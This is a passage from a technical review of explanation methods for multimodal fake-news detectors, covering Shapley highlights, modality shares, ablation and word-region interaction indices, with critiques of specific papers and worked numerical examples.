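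"TPMtv" and the Fox News logo raise a different worry because they name sources. If most training posts that mention TPMtv are real, the model can do well by recognising the outlet, much as a model could have used "Reuters" in the collection that Verma audited. Recognising an outlet doesn't check the claim itself, and anyone can add a logo to a false post, though a human reader might reasonably give some weight to an outlet's record. Detectors do learn source cues, so this explanation of the highlight should be tested before accepting a more flattering one. The simplest test would swap outlet names between real and fake posts and change nothing else.

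The discussion of the two posts also omits their labels, the model's verdicts, and whether each named word counted towards "real" or "fake". If "Abortion" pushed a real post towards "fake", the word would be just as relevant to the topic, but the highlight would be evidence of a fault.

Even if both highlights were faultless, they would be weak evidence about the highlights on other posts. Joshi and colleagues chose the two examples and do not say how. If only a tenth of the 188 test posts had sensible highlights, there would still be about 19 to choose from. Random selection would help, but two posts would still be too few. If 22% of all highlights were sensible, two randomly chosen posts would both have sensible highlights about one time in twenty.

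### What the Shapley calculation leaves unstated

Joshi and colleagues do not say what the players were, how they masked them or how many coalitions they ran. If every image patch was a player, there could easily have been 196 players before counting words. With that many, a few hundred coalitions would give very noisy Shapley values.

*The Query Channel* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a model for which the correct highlight is known. The model adds up the brightness of the pixels in a face and adds random noise, so a correct highlight covers only the face. Runs on 300 masked copies of the picture were enough to recover the face clearly when the picture had few regions. No method can recover a reliable highlight from 300 runs once the number of regions passes a critical value. Readers can't tell whether a published highlight is within that limit without knowing how many regions and runs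 were used.

SceneGraMMi's second branch creates a further ambiguity. The paper doesn't specify whether the program kept the full post's scene graphs when it masked a word or patch, or built new ones from what remained. Suppose a post scores 0.80 for "real". With the original graphs, masking "Reagan" might lower the score only to 0.76, because the text graph still contains the name. With a new graph built from the masked text, the score might fall to 0.62. The word's effect on the full post's score would then be either 0.04 or 0.18.

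Keeping the graphs fixed would limit the highlights to the transformer branch, although the ablations suggest that the graphs matter too. If the graphs are rebuilt, the program that generates the image graph might label a black square as an object, or omit the relation between two objects because one is hidden. The highlights would then attribute the effect of that error to the word or patch.

### Highlights from other detectors

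Three newer detectors come with similar figures. *Explainable multilingual and multimodal fake-news detection* (Jadhav, Meshram and colleagues, 2025) introduces HEMT-Fake, which combines an article's text and image with data about its source and spread. *Multimodal and Multilingual Fake News Detection Using MuRIL and Vision Transformers* (Vedaksha, Vinayak and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for Indian news in mixed languages. *Exploring Content and Social Connections of Fake News* (Lourenço, Paes and Weyde, 2025) presents mu2X, which is multimodal in a different sense, because it uses a tweet's text, its counts of replies, quotes and retweets, and its links to other tweets and users, but no images.

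| Source | Published highlights | Errors with highlights | Tests of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Shapley values for text and image, two posts | None | None |
| Jadhav and colleagues | SHAP and LIME for words, one article | None | Ratings by people |
| Vedaksha and colleagues | SHAP for words and a gradient heatmap for the image, one figure | None | None |
| Lourenço and colleagues | Selected features for two tweets, with word scores for one | None | Simulated users and random features |

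None of the four teams explains how it chose its examples.

Jadhav and colleagues report using 500 background samples for SHAP and 5,000 masked copies for LIME, which is more detail about settings than the SceneGraMMi paper gives. They describe SHAP as covering text and images, but their published example colours only words. They also list four misclassified articles, including a satirical item in Marathi, "Aliens land in Pune to inaugurate metro", which the model labelled "real", and a real article about healthcare reforms with an unrelated hospital photograph, which it labelled "fake". They blame the image for the second error and could have checked this with a highlight, but they print none for any of the four articles.

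Jadhav and colleagues' main evidence for their explanations is that people rated 82% of them meaningful. The paper attributes this figure to five journalists in one passage and to twelve participants, mostly students, in another. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, such ratings measure plausibility. Jadhav and colleagues also define a measure of fidelity, the correlation between the explanation's scores and the model's output, but report no values for it.

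In the detector by Vedaksha and colleagues, SHAP gave words such as "banned" and "shocking" high scores for "fake". Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find the image areas behind a classification, highlighted politicians' faces. Vedaksha and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model learned meaningful features and did not exploit the background. But a true report of a ban also contains "banned", and a model could learn that certain politicians often appear in fake posts. Backgrounds can also be relevant. In the Port Ellis post, the only sign of deception in the photograph is the building behind the floating cars, which a model that concentrated on the foreground would miss.

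Older papers drew similar conclusions from attention maps. *ETMA* (2022) presents two fake posts in which highlighted words such as "agitators" and "election" have no counterpart in the image, and a real post in which "supporters", "protest" and "rally" do. The paper explains this by saying that the model detects whether words and image match. If this is right, highlighted words should lack a counterpart more often in fake posts than in real ones across the whole test set. Three posts are too few to show that, and many true stories also contain words like "election" that are hard to match to anything in a photograph.

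An earlier paper, *Cross-modal Consistency Learning with Fine-grained Fusion Network for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2023), does include a misclassified post. It presents three posts and marks the words and image regions on which its model focused. These marks come from the model's own matching of text and image, so they are not Shapley values. In a fake post that the model caught, they fall on the word "fish" and on a pig's head. In a real post, they fall on "car" and on a car. In the third, they fall on "Together" and on two people standing together, which is as good a match as the car. The model couldn't recognise the people and wrongly classified the post as real, but a reader who saw only the marks would have had no reason to doubt that verdict.

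Confusing highlights may also be more common than these figures suggest. In materials science, *Machine-learning-enabled interpretation of tribological deformation patterns in large-scale MD data* (2025) describes a classifier for simulations of materials under friction, which reads an image together with numerical data. In many cases, the regions that SHAP marked as influential did not fit the predicted class, and the image and data explanations for the same sample were often hard to reconcile. The numerical data stayed fixed while SHAP masked the image, because varying both would have taken too much computation. Misinformation detectors also combine different kinds of input, so their highlights are probably not always as clear as the published ones.

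### How mu2X's explanations were tested

Lourenço and colleagues explain mu2X with two methods. GraphLIME, a version of LIME for networks of connected items, selects the features that best account for the predictions in a tweet's neighbourhood. Integrated gradients then score individual words.

Their first example is a tweet announcing a coronavirus vaccine that cures patients within three hours. The model called it misinformation, and GraphLIME selected the tweet's counts of retweets (26) and replies (42). Lourenço and colleagues looked up the users behind them and found that their other tweets also tended to be classified as misinformation. They concluded that users who retweet tend to spread misinformation. But the selected counts don't identify who retweeted, so this interpretation may be true of those users without being what the model used.

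The second example, a factual tweet about a protest in Berlin, has highlights on "protest against #coronavirus" and on "Let's see what happens to #Germany". Lourenço and colleagues note that these phrases contributed to the correct verdict. The second phrase has no obvious bearing on whether the tweet is true.

Lourenço and colleagues also tallied which kinds of feature GraphLIME selected across their data. When it selected only one, that one was most often one of the counts, in every language they tested. The tally shows that the vaccine tweet is typical in at least one respect, which none of the other three papers establishes for its examples.

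They then tested whether the explanations could help someone decide which predictions to trust. In each of 25 rounds, they randomly declared 30% of the features untrustworthy. If removing those features changed a prediction, they labelled it untrustworthy. A simulated user guessed this label from the explanation alone, by removing the untrustworthy features it listed and estimating the effect with a linear model. For the full model, the guesses had an F1 score between 0.81 and 0.82, whether the explanation listed one feature or ten.

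Lourenço and colleagues take scores above 0.80 as confirmation that the explanations are reliable. Whether the scores show this depends on how often the predictions were trustworthy, which they don't report. If two thirds were, a simulated user who ignored the explanations and trusted every prediction would have a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.80. Ten features helped no more than one, which also suggests that the explanations may have added little. Running the same test with randomly chosen features as the explanation would have shown whether the real explanations helped.

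In another test, Lourenço and colleagues added random numbers to the input as extra features, retrained the classifier and checked whether the explanations selected any of them. With little noise, explanations of the text-based and full models mostly selected none. With more noise, they selected none or one about equally often. An even split would be no better than chance if each explanation listed one feature and half of the features were noise, but the paper doesn't specify how many features each explanation listed. The test can also count a faithful explanation as wrong, because the classifier may have learned accidental patterns in the random features during training.

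These tests are weak, and Lourenço and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work. Still, either test could have produced evidence against their explanations, which a figure showing two chosen posts could not.

### What selected examples can reveal

If the attribution is accurate, a single highlighted post can show that a model sometimes relies on something irrelevant, but a few posts with relevant highlights cannot rule this out.

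In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to study the classification of scanned documents from the RVL-CDIP collection, where identification codes on the pages are a known shortcut. When they divided the pages into text boxes or a regular grid, the highlights showed that the model used the codes. When they used superpixels, which suit photographs better than printed pages, the highlights often hid this. A highlight can therefore expose a shortcut only if the regions separate it from everything else. For a news post, that might mean treating each logo, watermark and line of lettering as a separate player in the Shapley calculation.

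Knowing a dataset's problems also helps in interpreting highlights. The printed codes in RVL-CDIP were already a known problem, but someone new to the collection might have seen one highlighted and thought it a sensible place for a document classifier to focus, just as "TPMtv" can pass for relevant content.

Highlights can also suggest a hypothesis when the fault is less obvious. *A New cross-domain strategy based XAI models for fake news detection* (2023) examines a text-only detector for COVID-19 news and includes a fake item that the model classified as real. In one of its examples, most of the highlighting in a sentence containing "experts say" counts towards "real". The model may have learned to treat a vague appeal to experts as a sign of truth. A developer could test this by adding "experts say" to many false claims, removing it from many true ones, and checking whether the scores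 change.

Joshi and colleagues' written error analysis of SceneGraMMi is more useful than the highlights for understanding what the model relies on. Fabricated posts that the model accepted as real often had detailed images, with many objects and relations in their scene graphs. Many of its other errors involved posts with a sparse image or none. This suggests that the model relies partly on visual detail as a sign that a post is real. Neither highlighted post shows this, and highlights are poorly suited to showing it because the effect of detail is spread over the whole picture and a missing image has no region to colour. Adding irrelevant objects to the images of fake posts would directly test whether detail has this effect.

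## How much text and images count across whole datasets

To measure how much a classifier depends on text and images in general, which a few highlighted posts can't show, researchers add up the Shapley values on the text and on the image in each post and average the totals over many posts. A cruder method is ablation, which removes the text or the image and measures how far performance falls. The two methods can produce different results for the same model.

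### Turning Shapley values into a share

Parcalabescu and Frank define a model's text share as

text share = Σ_text |φ_j| / (Σ_text |φ_j| + Σ_image |φ_j|)

where φ_j is the Shapley value of token or patch j. The image share is the remainder. In the "Dam burst" post, the two words have values of 0.25 and 0.05 and the photograph has 0.10, so the text share is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. Like the values themselves, the share depends on how the analyst divides and masks the photograph.

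Because the formula ignores signs, opposing effects don't cancel. If one image patch raises the score by 0.10 and another lowers it by 0.10, their net effect is zero, yet both increase the image's share. The share also doesn't measure how large the effects are. A post whose values are all below 0.001 can have the same 50% share as one where every word can change the verdict.

Parcalabescu and Frank designed the measure because ablation can fail for models that judge whether a caption fits an image. Suppose a model correctly rejects a caption about a cat beside a photograph of a dog. When the photograph is removed, the model still finds no match and rejects the caption. Its accuracy doesn't change, so the ablation assigns the photograph no importance, even if the model did compare it with the caption. A misinformation classifier that answers "fake" whenever a photograph is missing would cause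 the same problem on mismatched pairs.

### What MM-SHAP found

In 2022, Parcalabescu and Frank measured text shares on 1,500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned images. They paired each photograph with its correct caption and with a random one. The last column below gives the proportion of photographs for which the model scored the correct caption higher.

| Model | Text share, correct caption | Text share, random caption | Correct caption scored higher |
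|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3% | 52.9% | 99.5% |
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 62.8% | 99.3% |
| ALBEF, tuned for image search | 63.4% | 54.3% | 99.8% |
| ALBEF, tuned for answering questions | 64.1% | 62.8% | 33.4% |

The first three models were almost equally accurate, but their text shares ranged from 35.5% (LXMERT) to 63.4%. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models rely mainly on text or on images, and these results suggest that the balance varies by model. It also varies by data, since LXMERT's text share rose by 27 points when the captions were random.

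The version of ALBEF in the last row accepted almost every caption, right or wrong, because its extra training had destroyed its ability to match captions to images. Its text share on correct captions was still within a percentage point of the working version's, so a similar text share doesn't show that a model works.

A counting test gave a similar result. LXMERT chose the correct caption 69.2% of the time when the correct number was small, but only 42.6% of the time when the correct number was large and the wrong one small. It had probably learned to favour small numbers, which are more common in captions. Its text share hardly changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank see this stability as a strength, since they wanted the measure to be independent of accuracy. It is a drawback for anyone looking for shortcuts, because a strong bias towards certain words barely affected the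 share.

Averages also hide differences between posts. Shares had a standard deviation of about 12 points across samples, so even if the average is 50%, many posts could be near 40% or 60%. Some of that spread will be noise from sampling the coalitions.

The shares were far more one-sided for models that answer in words. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) tested four open models of this kind, each with 7 billion parameters. When the models answered questions about photographs, text shares ranged from 85% to 97%. When they explained their answers, the text share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower, and the drop was larger if the model wrote its reasoning before answering.

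Parcalabescu and Frank leave open whether the models or the tasks cause this reliance on text. Part of the reason may be that the text includes the question, and a model has little chance of answering correctly without it. An analyst who applies the method to a model prompted for a misinformation verdict should therefore score the post's caption separately from the instructions. Otherwise the words "Is this post fake?" could account for much of the text share.

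### Text and image as two players

In *Unveiling Modality Bias*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied Shapley values to two misinformation datasets, MMFakeBench and Fakeddit, which consists of Reddit posts. They treated the whole text and the whole image as the players, and wanted to identify the individual posts that a detector can classify from the text or the image alone.

The value function gives a correct prediction a score equal to the number of inputs shown, and gives a wrong prediction or an empty post a score of 0. The method uses three separate models, one for images, one for text and one for both, rather than masking parts of a post for a single classifier.

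For example, a post might pair the false caption "Dam above Port Ellis has burst" with a genuine photograph of a river. The image-only model wrongly classifies the post as real and scores 0 points, while the text-only model and the joint model correctly classify it as fake and score 1 and 2 points. The text adds 1 point if it comes first and 2 if it comes after the image, so its value is the average, 1.5. The image adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after the text, so its value is 0.5. The post is labelled "text" because the text has the higher value, and it would be labelled "balanced" if the two values were equal.

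| Image-only model | Text-only model | Joint model | Image value | Text value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | 0.5 | 1.5 | text |
| right | right | right | 1 | 1 | balanced |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 1 | balanced |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | balanced |

"Balanced" therefore covers posts for which either input is enough, posts that need both, and posts that all three models get wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the label is meaningless when every model is wrong, but the second and third rows are just as big a problem. The original Port Ellis post, with a true caption and a genuine photograph of the wrong town, belongs in the third row, yet it has the same values as a post with an obviously false caption and an obviously edited photograph.

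Under the published formula, the joint model doesn't affect the label. Its score contributes equally to the text and image Shapley values, so the difference between them is always the image-only score minus the text-only score. When Lin and colleagues replaced the joint model, the label's accuracy stayed at 48.67% on MMFakeBench but fell from 71.67% to 68.67% on Fakeddit, a drop the formula can't explain.

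These accuracies measure how often the Shapley label matched a human label. Three graduate students in computer science rated 300 posts from each dataset for how well the image alone, the text alone, or only the combination would let them decide. The highest average rating determined the label, and the students agreed closely. 75% of the Fakeddit posts and 74% of the MMFakeBench posts were labelled "balanced", so always answering "balanced" would have been more accurate than the Shapley label, which scored 71.67% on Fakeddit and 48.67% on MMFakeBench.

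The Shapley label still carries some information. On MMFakeBench, the students labelled only 13% of posts "text", but they gave that label to 64% of the posts whose Shapley label was "text". The Shapley "image" label matched theirs much less often, for 11% of the posts that received it on MMFakeBench and none on Fakeddit.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the students were asked. They chose "balanced" when they needed both the text and the image, while the Shapley label also covers posts for which either is enough. They also judged what a person would need, which may differ from what a detector uses. If a detector relied on a shortcut in the caption, a "text" label that correctly described the detector could be counted as an error.

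The results also depended heavily on the choice of detectors. Across four combinations, the Shapley label's accuracy ranged from 54.67% to 71.67% on Fakeddit and from 40.67% to 61.67% on MMFakeBench. Lin and colleagues did better with a majority vote between the Shapley label and two other methods, one using attention and gradients and the other using counterfactual inputs. The vote matched the students on 79.33% of Fakeddit posts and 83.33% of MMFakeBench posts, but changing detectors could lower these figures to 68.33% and 60.00%.

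As a further check, they masked 60% of the text or image and reran the joint detector. On MMFakeBench, masking text lowered accuracy by 28.57 points on posts that the vote had labelled "text", but by only 1.15 points on those labelled "image". Masking images lowered accuracy by 3.64 points on the "image" posts and by 6.12 points on the "text" posts. The labels are therefore much better at identifying posts where the detector relies on text than posts where it relies on the image.

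With stronger detectors, the Shapley label no longer distinguished between posts on MMFakeBench. After fine-tuning, a large vision-language model classified every validation post correctly from the image alone, and a language model did so from the text alone, so every post was labelled "balanced". Lin and colleagues treat this as a limit of the measure, but it also casts doubt on the data. MMFakeBench includes mismatched pairs whose caption and image can both be genuine, so neither alone should be enough to classify them perfectly. The perfect scores more likely come from cues unrelated to truth, or from overlap between training and validation posts.

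### Removing the text or the image

Ablation can mean training a new model without one input, or removing that input from a model that is already trained. A new text-only model shows how well the captions predict the labels. Removing images from a trained model shows how much that model depends on them.

*VERITE* trains separate text-only and multimodal models and tests them on COSMOS, a benchmark of 1,700 image-caption pairs. The best text-only model classified 72.6% of the pairs correctly, while two multimodal models trained on the same data reached 66.9% and 61.8%. On held-out posts from their training data, the multimodal models did better, with about 94% accuracy against 86.9% for the text-only model. Learning from images therefore improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on COSMOS.

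The image was the stronger input on VMU-Twitter, a collection of tweets. With a proper validation set, an image-only model reached 81.0% accuracy, while the multimodal versions reached about 77%. In one example, the multimodal model classified a photograph the same way with its own caption as with two unrelated ones.

Sharma and Patil instead removed one input from trained detectors. Over 675 comparisons, removing the images lowered macro-precision by an average of 13.42 points, and removing the text lowered it by 4.83. They also calculated SHAP image shares for the same detectors, so the two measures can be compared directly. The fourth column below shows the drop from removing images as a share of the two drops combined.

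| Dataset | Loss without images | Loss without text | Images' part of the losses | SHAP image share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRAGeNews | 21.68 | 6.48 | 77% | 67.1% |
| MMFakeBench | 9.62 | 6.61 | 59% | 53.8% |
| VLDBench | 8.96 | 1.39 | 87% | 63.8% |
| All | 13.42 | 4.83 | 74% | 61.6% |

Images count for more than text on all three datasets by both methods, and Sharma and Patil say that the two patterns match almost exactly. But the amounts differ, with the largest imbalance on VLDBench when measured by the losses and on MiRAGeNews when measured by SHAP.

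Removing an input can lower a model's performance for reasons that have little to do with the information the input contained. On MiRAGeNews, removing the images cut the macro-precision of late-fusion detectors with a logistic-regression head from 91.4% to 47.9%, but the chance that they scored a random fake post above a random real one fell only from 96.5% to 87.3%. The detectors could still separate fake posts from real ones quite well using the text. Removing the images had probably shifted their scores, so the usual threshold no longer suited them.

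### Why datasets differ

Images dominate in Sharma and Patil's tests and text dominates on COSMOS, largely because the datasets contain different kinds of deception. MiRAGeNews is a collection of AI-generated news, so signs that an image was generated can reveal the label. VLDBench pairs whole articles with images, and detectors average only about 63% macro-precision on it even with both inputs. This low starting point helps explain why performance drops by only 1.39 points when the text is removed.

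*VERITE* examined a random sample of 200 COSMOS pairs and found that 41% made a false claim beside a loosely related image, while in another 7% the caption only reinforced a misleading image. A text-only model can do well on such data without detecting a mismatch. *VERITE* also examined 300 Fakeddit pairs and estimated that 41% contained manipulated images, which favours image-only models. VMU-Twitter's training set has only 410 images for roughly 17,000 tweets, so a model can learn the label of each image and ignore the text. In small political datasets, by contrast, text can count for more than images, as SceneGraMMi's ablations suggest.

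*VERITE* is a benchmark of 1,000 image-caption pairs, built to counter these biases, in which a model must classify each pair as true, miscaptioned or out-of-context. Each genuine photograph appears once with a true caption and once with a false one, and nearly every true caption also appears with an out-of-context photograph. Because of this repetition, a model that sees only the images or only the captions can get at most about two thirds right. The best multimodal model reached 52.1%, against 43.7% for text alone and 34.8% for images alone. Random guessing would give about 33%, so the text-only score suggests that the captions still contained some clues.

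Because of these differences, an average over a mixed dataset can mislead. If a detector has a 90% text share on posts with false text and a 10% text share on an equal number of posts with manipulated images, its average text share is 50%, which looks balanced. Separate averages for each kind of deception would show that it relied almost entirely on text for the first and on images for the second.

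### A more balanced share with a worse model

In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) changed a hateful-meme classifier's modality share and checked whether its behaviour changed with it. The text share initially averaged 83%. When they retrained the classifier with a machine-written description of each image added to the meme's text, the text share fell to 52%, even though there was now more text. They concluded that the descriptions had directed the model's attention to the images.

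After retraining, the classifier's text and image shares were nearly balanced, but it performed worse. On one dataset, its F1 score for ordinary memes fell from 0.62 to 0.49. The researchers also made harmless versions of 100 hateful memes showing famous people, either by changing the person in the picture or by rewriting the text. Averaged over three training sets, F1 fell from 0.34 to 0.23 on the memes with a new picture and from 0.53 to 0.42 on those with new text, so the gap between the two remained at about 0.19.

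These shares are flawed because the published algorithm adds up signed Shapley values, so positive and negative effects cancel. If the text totals 0.30 and the image −0.10, for example, the text share comes out at 150%. The 83% and 52% therefore can't be compared directly with MM-SHAP's figures, and part of the drop may come from cancellation. The test with altered memes doesn't have this problem.

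### Asking the model which input it used

Users can ask a large vision-language model which input its answer depended on. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, checked such statements for ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave each model two inputs, asked which answer it would have given from each one alone, and then ran it on each input separately. If only the text reproduced the joint answer, the text was enough, and if neither input did, the model had needed both.

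This procedure treats "either is enough" and "both needed" as different outcomes, while Lin and colleagues' label merges them. It also compares the model's answers with each other instead of with the correct label, so it works when the model is wrong.

One task was to name a film's genres from its poster and plot summary. In the models' self-reports, the text alone was enough for 48.8% of films, but in the tests it was enough for only 25.5%. Both inputs were needed for 14.3% of films according to the self-reports, and for 38% according to the tests.

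Javadov and colleagues also withheld one input, asked the models whether supplying it would change their answer, and then supplied it. In the median setting of the film task, the answer changed for 70.1% of films, partly because adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change. The median rate of predicted change was no higher than 9.6% on any of the four tasks. Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and condition. None of the tasks involved misinformation, but the results are a good reason to test a model's statement that it checked the photograph before accepting it.

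### Why a balanced share does not show a comparison

A very low image share on out-of-context posts suggests that the detector probably isn't comparing the photograph with the caption, which it needs to do because these posts can't be identified from the caption alone. On posts with false text, a low image share may be appropriate. Shares can also show whether retraining has changed a model's reliance on images, provided that the posts, players and masking stay the same.

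A balanced share is much harder to interpret. Two hypothetical classifiers both give the Port Ellis post 0.90 for "fake" and give 0.50 with no input. The first gives 0.70 to the caption alone and 0.70 to the photograph alone, because it has learned that flood warnings and pictures of floating cars are both common in fake posts. The second gives 0.50 to either one alone and 0.90 only to both together, because it then detects that the building is the wrong one. The caption and photograph each get a Shapley value of 0.20 in both classifiers, so the text share is 50% in both. Yet the first classifier would also give 0.90 to the same caption with a genuine photograph of floating cars in Port Ellis.

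Sharma and Patil reported an average image share of about 61.6% for both early and late fusion, even though a late-fusion head never receives the details it would need to compare a caption with a photograph.

A finding that a model needed both inputs doesn't show that it did more than add up their separate effects. Suppose a classifier's score starts at 0.30, and the caption and the photograph each add 0.15. Either input alone gives 0.45, which means "real", and both together give 0.60, which means "fake".

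Swapping photographs between posts is a stricter test. Exchanging the photographs of two genuine posts about different floods creates two out-of-context posts. A classifier that only adds a caption score to a photograph score can't classify all four correctly. The swapped pair contains the same captions and photographs as the genuine pair, so both pairs have the same total score. Both swapped posts therefore can't score above the threshold for "fake" while both genuine posts score below it.

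## Attributing the verdict to pairs of words and image regions

The two hypothetical classifiers both had a text share of 50% on the out-of-context Port Ellis post. Separate scores for the caption and the photograph cannot distinguish them, but an interaction score for the pair can. In the table below, the adding classifier relies on two separate cues, while the comparing classifier responds only to the pair.

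| | Adding classifier | Comparing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Caption only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Photograph only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Both visible | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.40 |

In the adding classifier, the photograph adds 0.20 whether or not the caption is visible. In the comparing classifier, it adds nothing to an empty post and 0.40 to the caption. Both averages are 0.20, and more sampling wouldn't separate them, because these values are already exact. The difference between the two additions does separate them, and that difference is the interaction:

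I = v(both) − v(caption) − v(photograph) + v(nothing)

For the comparing classifier this gives 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.40, and for the adding classifier it gives 0.90 − 0.70 − 0.70 + 0.50 = 0.

A player's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half of each of its interactions. *MSCR* (2026), which presents a training method for multimodal models, recovers the separate effect by subtracting those halves. This gives the photograph a separate effect of 0.20 in the adding classifier and zero in the comparing one.

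### The Shapley interaction index

With more than two players, the interaction between two of them can depend on what else is visible. The Shapley interaction index averages it over every coalition S that contains neither i nor j:

I_ij = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The second bracket is the two-player formula with S also visible. The weights in the first bracket amount to picking a size for S uniformly from 0 to n − 2, then picking a coalition of that size at random.

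In the "Dam burst" post, the interaction between "burst" and the photograph is 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.20 when "dam" is masked and 0.90 − 0.70 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.20 when it is visible, so their index is 0.20. The index is 0.10 for "burst" and "dam" and zero for "dam" and the photograph. The photograph's entire Shapley value is 0.10, which is half of its index with "burst", so the photograph has no separate effect.

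Published formulas differ by constant factors, so readers can't compare the sizes of interactions across papers without checking the formulas. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) prints the index with an extra 2 in the denominator, which would give the comparing classifier 0.20. The version in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) would give it 0.10. The sampling procedures in both papers omit these factors and would return 0.40. The factors don't change the signs or rankings of interactions within one post.

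### Positive and negative interactions

An interaction is positive when two players together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when they raise it by less. A negative interaction can have different causes. If the score is 0.50 with neither the caption nor the photograph, and 0.70 with either one or both, the two are redundant and the interaction is −0.20. The interaction is also −0.20 if the caption alone raises the score to 0.70, but the photograph alone leaves it at 0.50 and both together give 0.50, because the photograph cancels the caption's effect.

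Kim and colleagues separate these cases with a second score, which compares the joint effect with the larger of the two separate effects. This score is high when one player has a strong positive effect and adding the other changes little. In this example, the redundant pair would score 0.20 and the cancelling pair would score zero.

As with Shapley values, the sign of an interaction depends on which output the analyst explains. In a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, a mismatch between a word and a region should appear as a negative interaction, while in a misinformation classifier the same mismatch should appear as a positive interaction for the "fake" output.

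### MultiSHAP's word-by-region heatmaps

Wang and Wang apply the index to every pair of text token and image patch. They cut each picture into 49 patches, so a ten-token question produces 490 interactions. They mask tokens and patches in the same way as MM-SHAP. A reader can view one word's interactions with every patch as a heatmap, or average the heatmaps over all words. Red marks positive interactions and blue marks negative ones.

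For the Port Ellis post, such a display could show whether "town hall" interacts with the columned building or with the floating cars. An ordinary highlight would give the building a single colour, which couldn't show which words it interacts with.

Wang and Wang tested two models that answer questions about pictures, one using everyday photographs from VQAv2 and the other using facial photographs of patients with rare genetic diseases. They also tested CLIP, which scored how well captions fit photographs from the MSCOCO and Flickr30K collections. In one MSCOCO example, the correct caption mentions a baby holding a banana and a false caption mentions a watermelon. The word "banana" has positive interactions with the image patches showing the fruit, while "watermelon" has negative interactions with the same patches. A detector of out-of-context posts needs to find this kind of mismatch, although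 anyone can see the one in this example.

To summarise a whole heatmap, Wang and Wang divide the sum of its positive interactions by the sum of the absolute values of all its interactions. They call this the synergy ratio, and a value above 0.5 means positive interactions outweigh negative ones.

| Data | Accuracy | Average synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 74.6% | 0.515 |
| Rare diseases | 62.7% | 0.517 |
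| MSCOCO | – | 0.558 |
| Flickr30K | – | 0.537 |

These averages are hard to interpret because random noise, with positive and negative values equally likely, would also give a ratio of about 0.5. Repeating the measurement with shuffled captions would have shown how much of each ratio comes from real matches. Wang and Wang report a higher ratio for a disease with distinctive facial features (0.613) than for one without them (0.543), but they compared only three diseases.

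The ratio doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones in the six question-answering examples that Wang and Wang print. The three correct answers have ratios of 0.54, 0.57 and 0.41, and the three wrong ones have 0.46, 0.62 and 0.42. Wang and Wang explain this by saying that positive and negative interactions can each be helpful or harmful. For instance, when a model correctly answers "no" to "Are both dogs white?", they interpret negative interactions with the white dog as filtering out misleading evidence. But they apply these labels after learning whether the answer was right, so almost any heatmap could fit one of them.

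In the example with the ratio of 0.62, the question is about the colour of the top of a bottle in a refrigerator. The cap is white, but strong positive interactions fall on colourful objects lower down. Wang and Wang conclude that background words and unrelated patches produced the model's high confidence. Their paper is inconsistent about the answer, which is "orange" in the main text but "white" in the appendix, where they describe the model as right for the wrong reasons.

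The paper also describes the explained score inconsistently, first as the score of the predicted answer and then, in the next sentence, as the score of the correct answer. If the heatmap explains the score for "white", positive interactions with the colourful objects can't account for the answer "orange". Removing those objects from the picture and asking the question again would show whether they affected the answer.

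Wang and Wang compare MultiSHAP with four other methods, including Grad-CAM, only in a table of features such as whether each one needs access to the model's internals. They don't measure whether MultiSHAP's heatmaps are more faithful. On a laptop with an Apple M2 Max chip, MultiSHAP took 17.5 seconds to process one picture and question with 32 sampled coalitions, and 70 seconds with 128. Processing 500 examples with 128 coalitions took almost ten hours.

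### FIxLIP and Banzhaf interactions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, present a related method called FIxLIP. It explains encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, which turn an image and a caption into separate embeddings and score how similar they are. FIxLIP fits a formula to predict the encoder's similarity scores for many masked copies of the image and caption as closely as possible. The formula has a constant, an effect for each token and patch, and an interaction for each pair, including pairs of two tokens or two patches.

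For the "Dam burst" post, KernelSHAP's linear model, which has no pair terms, predicted the wrong score for all six coalitions between the empty post and the full one. A formula with pair terms reproduces all eight scores, using a constant of 0.50, a separate effect of 0.10 for "burst", and interactions of 0.10 between "burst" and "dam" and 0.20 between "burst" and the photograph.

FIxLIP differs from the Shapley index in how often it samples each coalition. In its masked copies, every token and patch stays visible with the same probability p, independently of the others. With p = 0.5, all coalitions are equally likely, and the results are called Banzhaf interactions. Other values of p give weighted Banzhaf interactions.

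For a post with 49 patches and eight tokens, a quarter of the weight in the Shapley index falls on coalitions that show fewer than 14 of the 55 players outside the pair. With p = 0.7, about 38 or 39 of them are usually visible, and coalitions of fewer than 14 almost never occur. Baniecki and colleagues prefer higher values of p when they want inputs that look more like those the model knows. (MultiSHAP's printed algorithm also draws all coalitions with equal probability, so it estimates Banzhaf interactions with p = 0.5, although Wang and Wang mention a refinement that samples by coalition size.)

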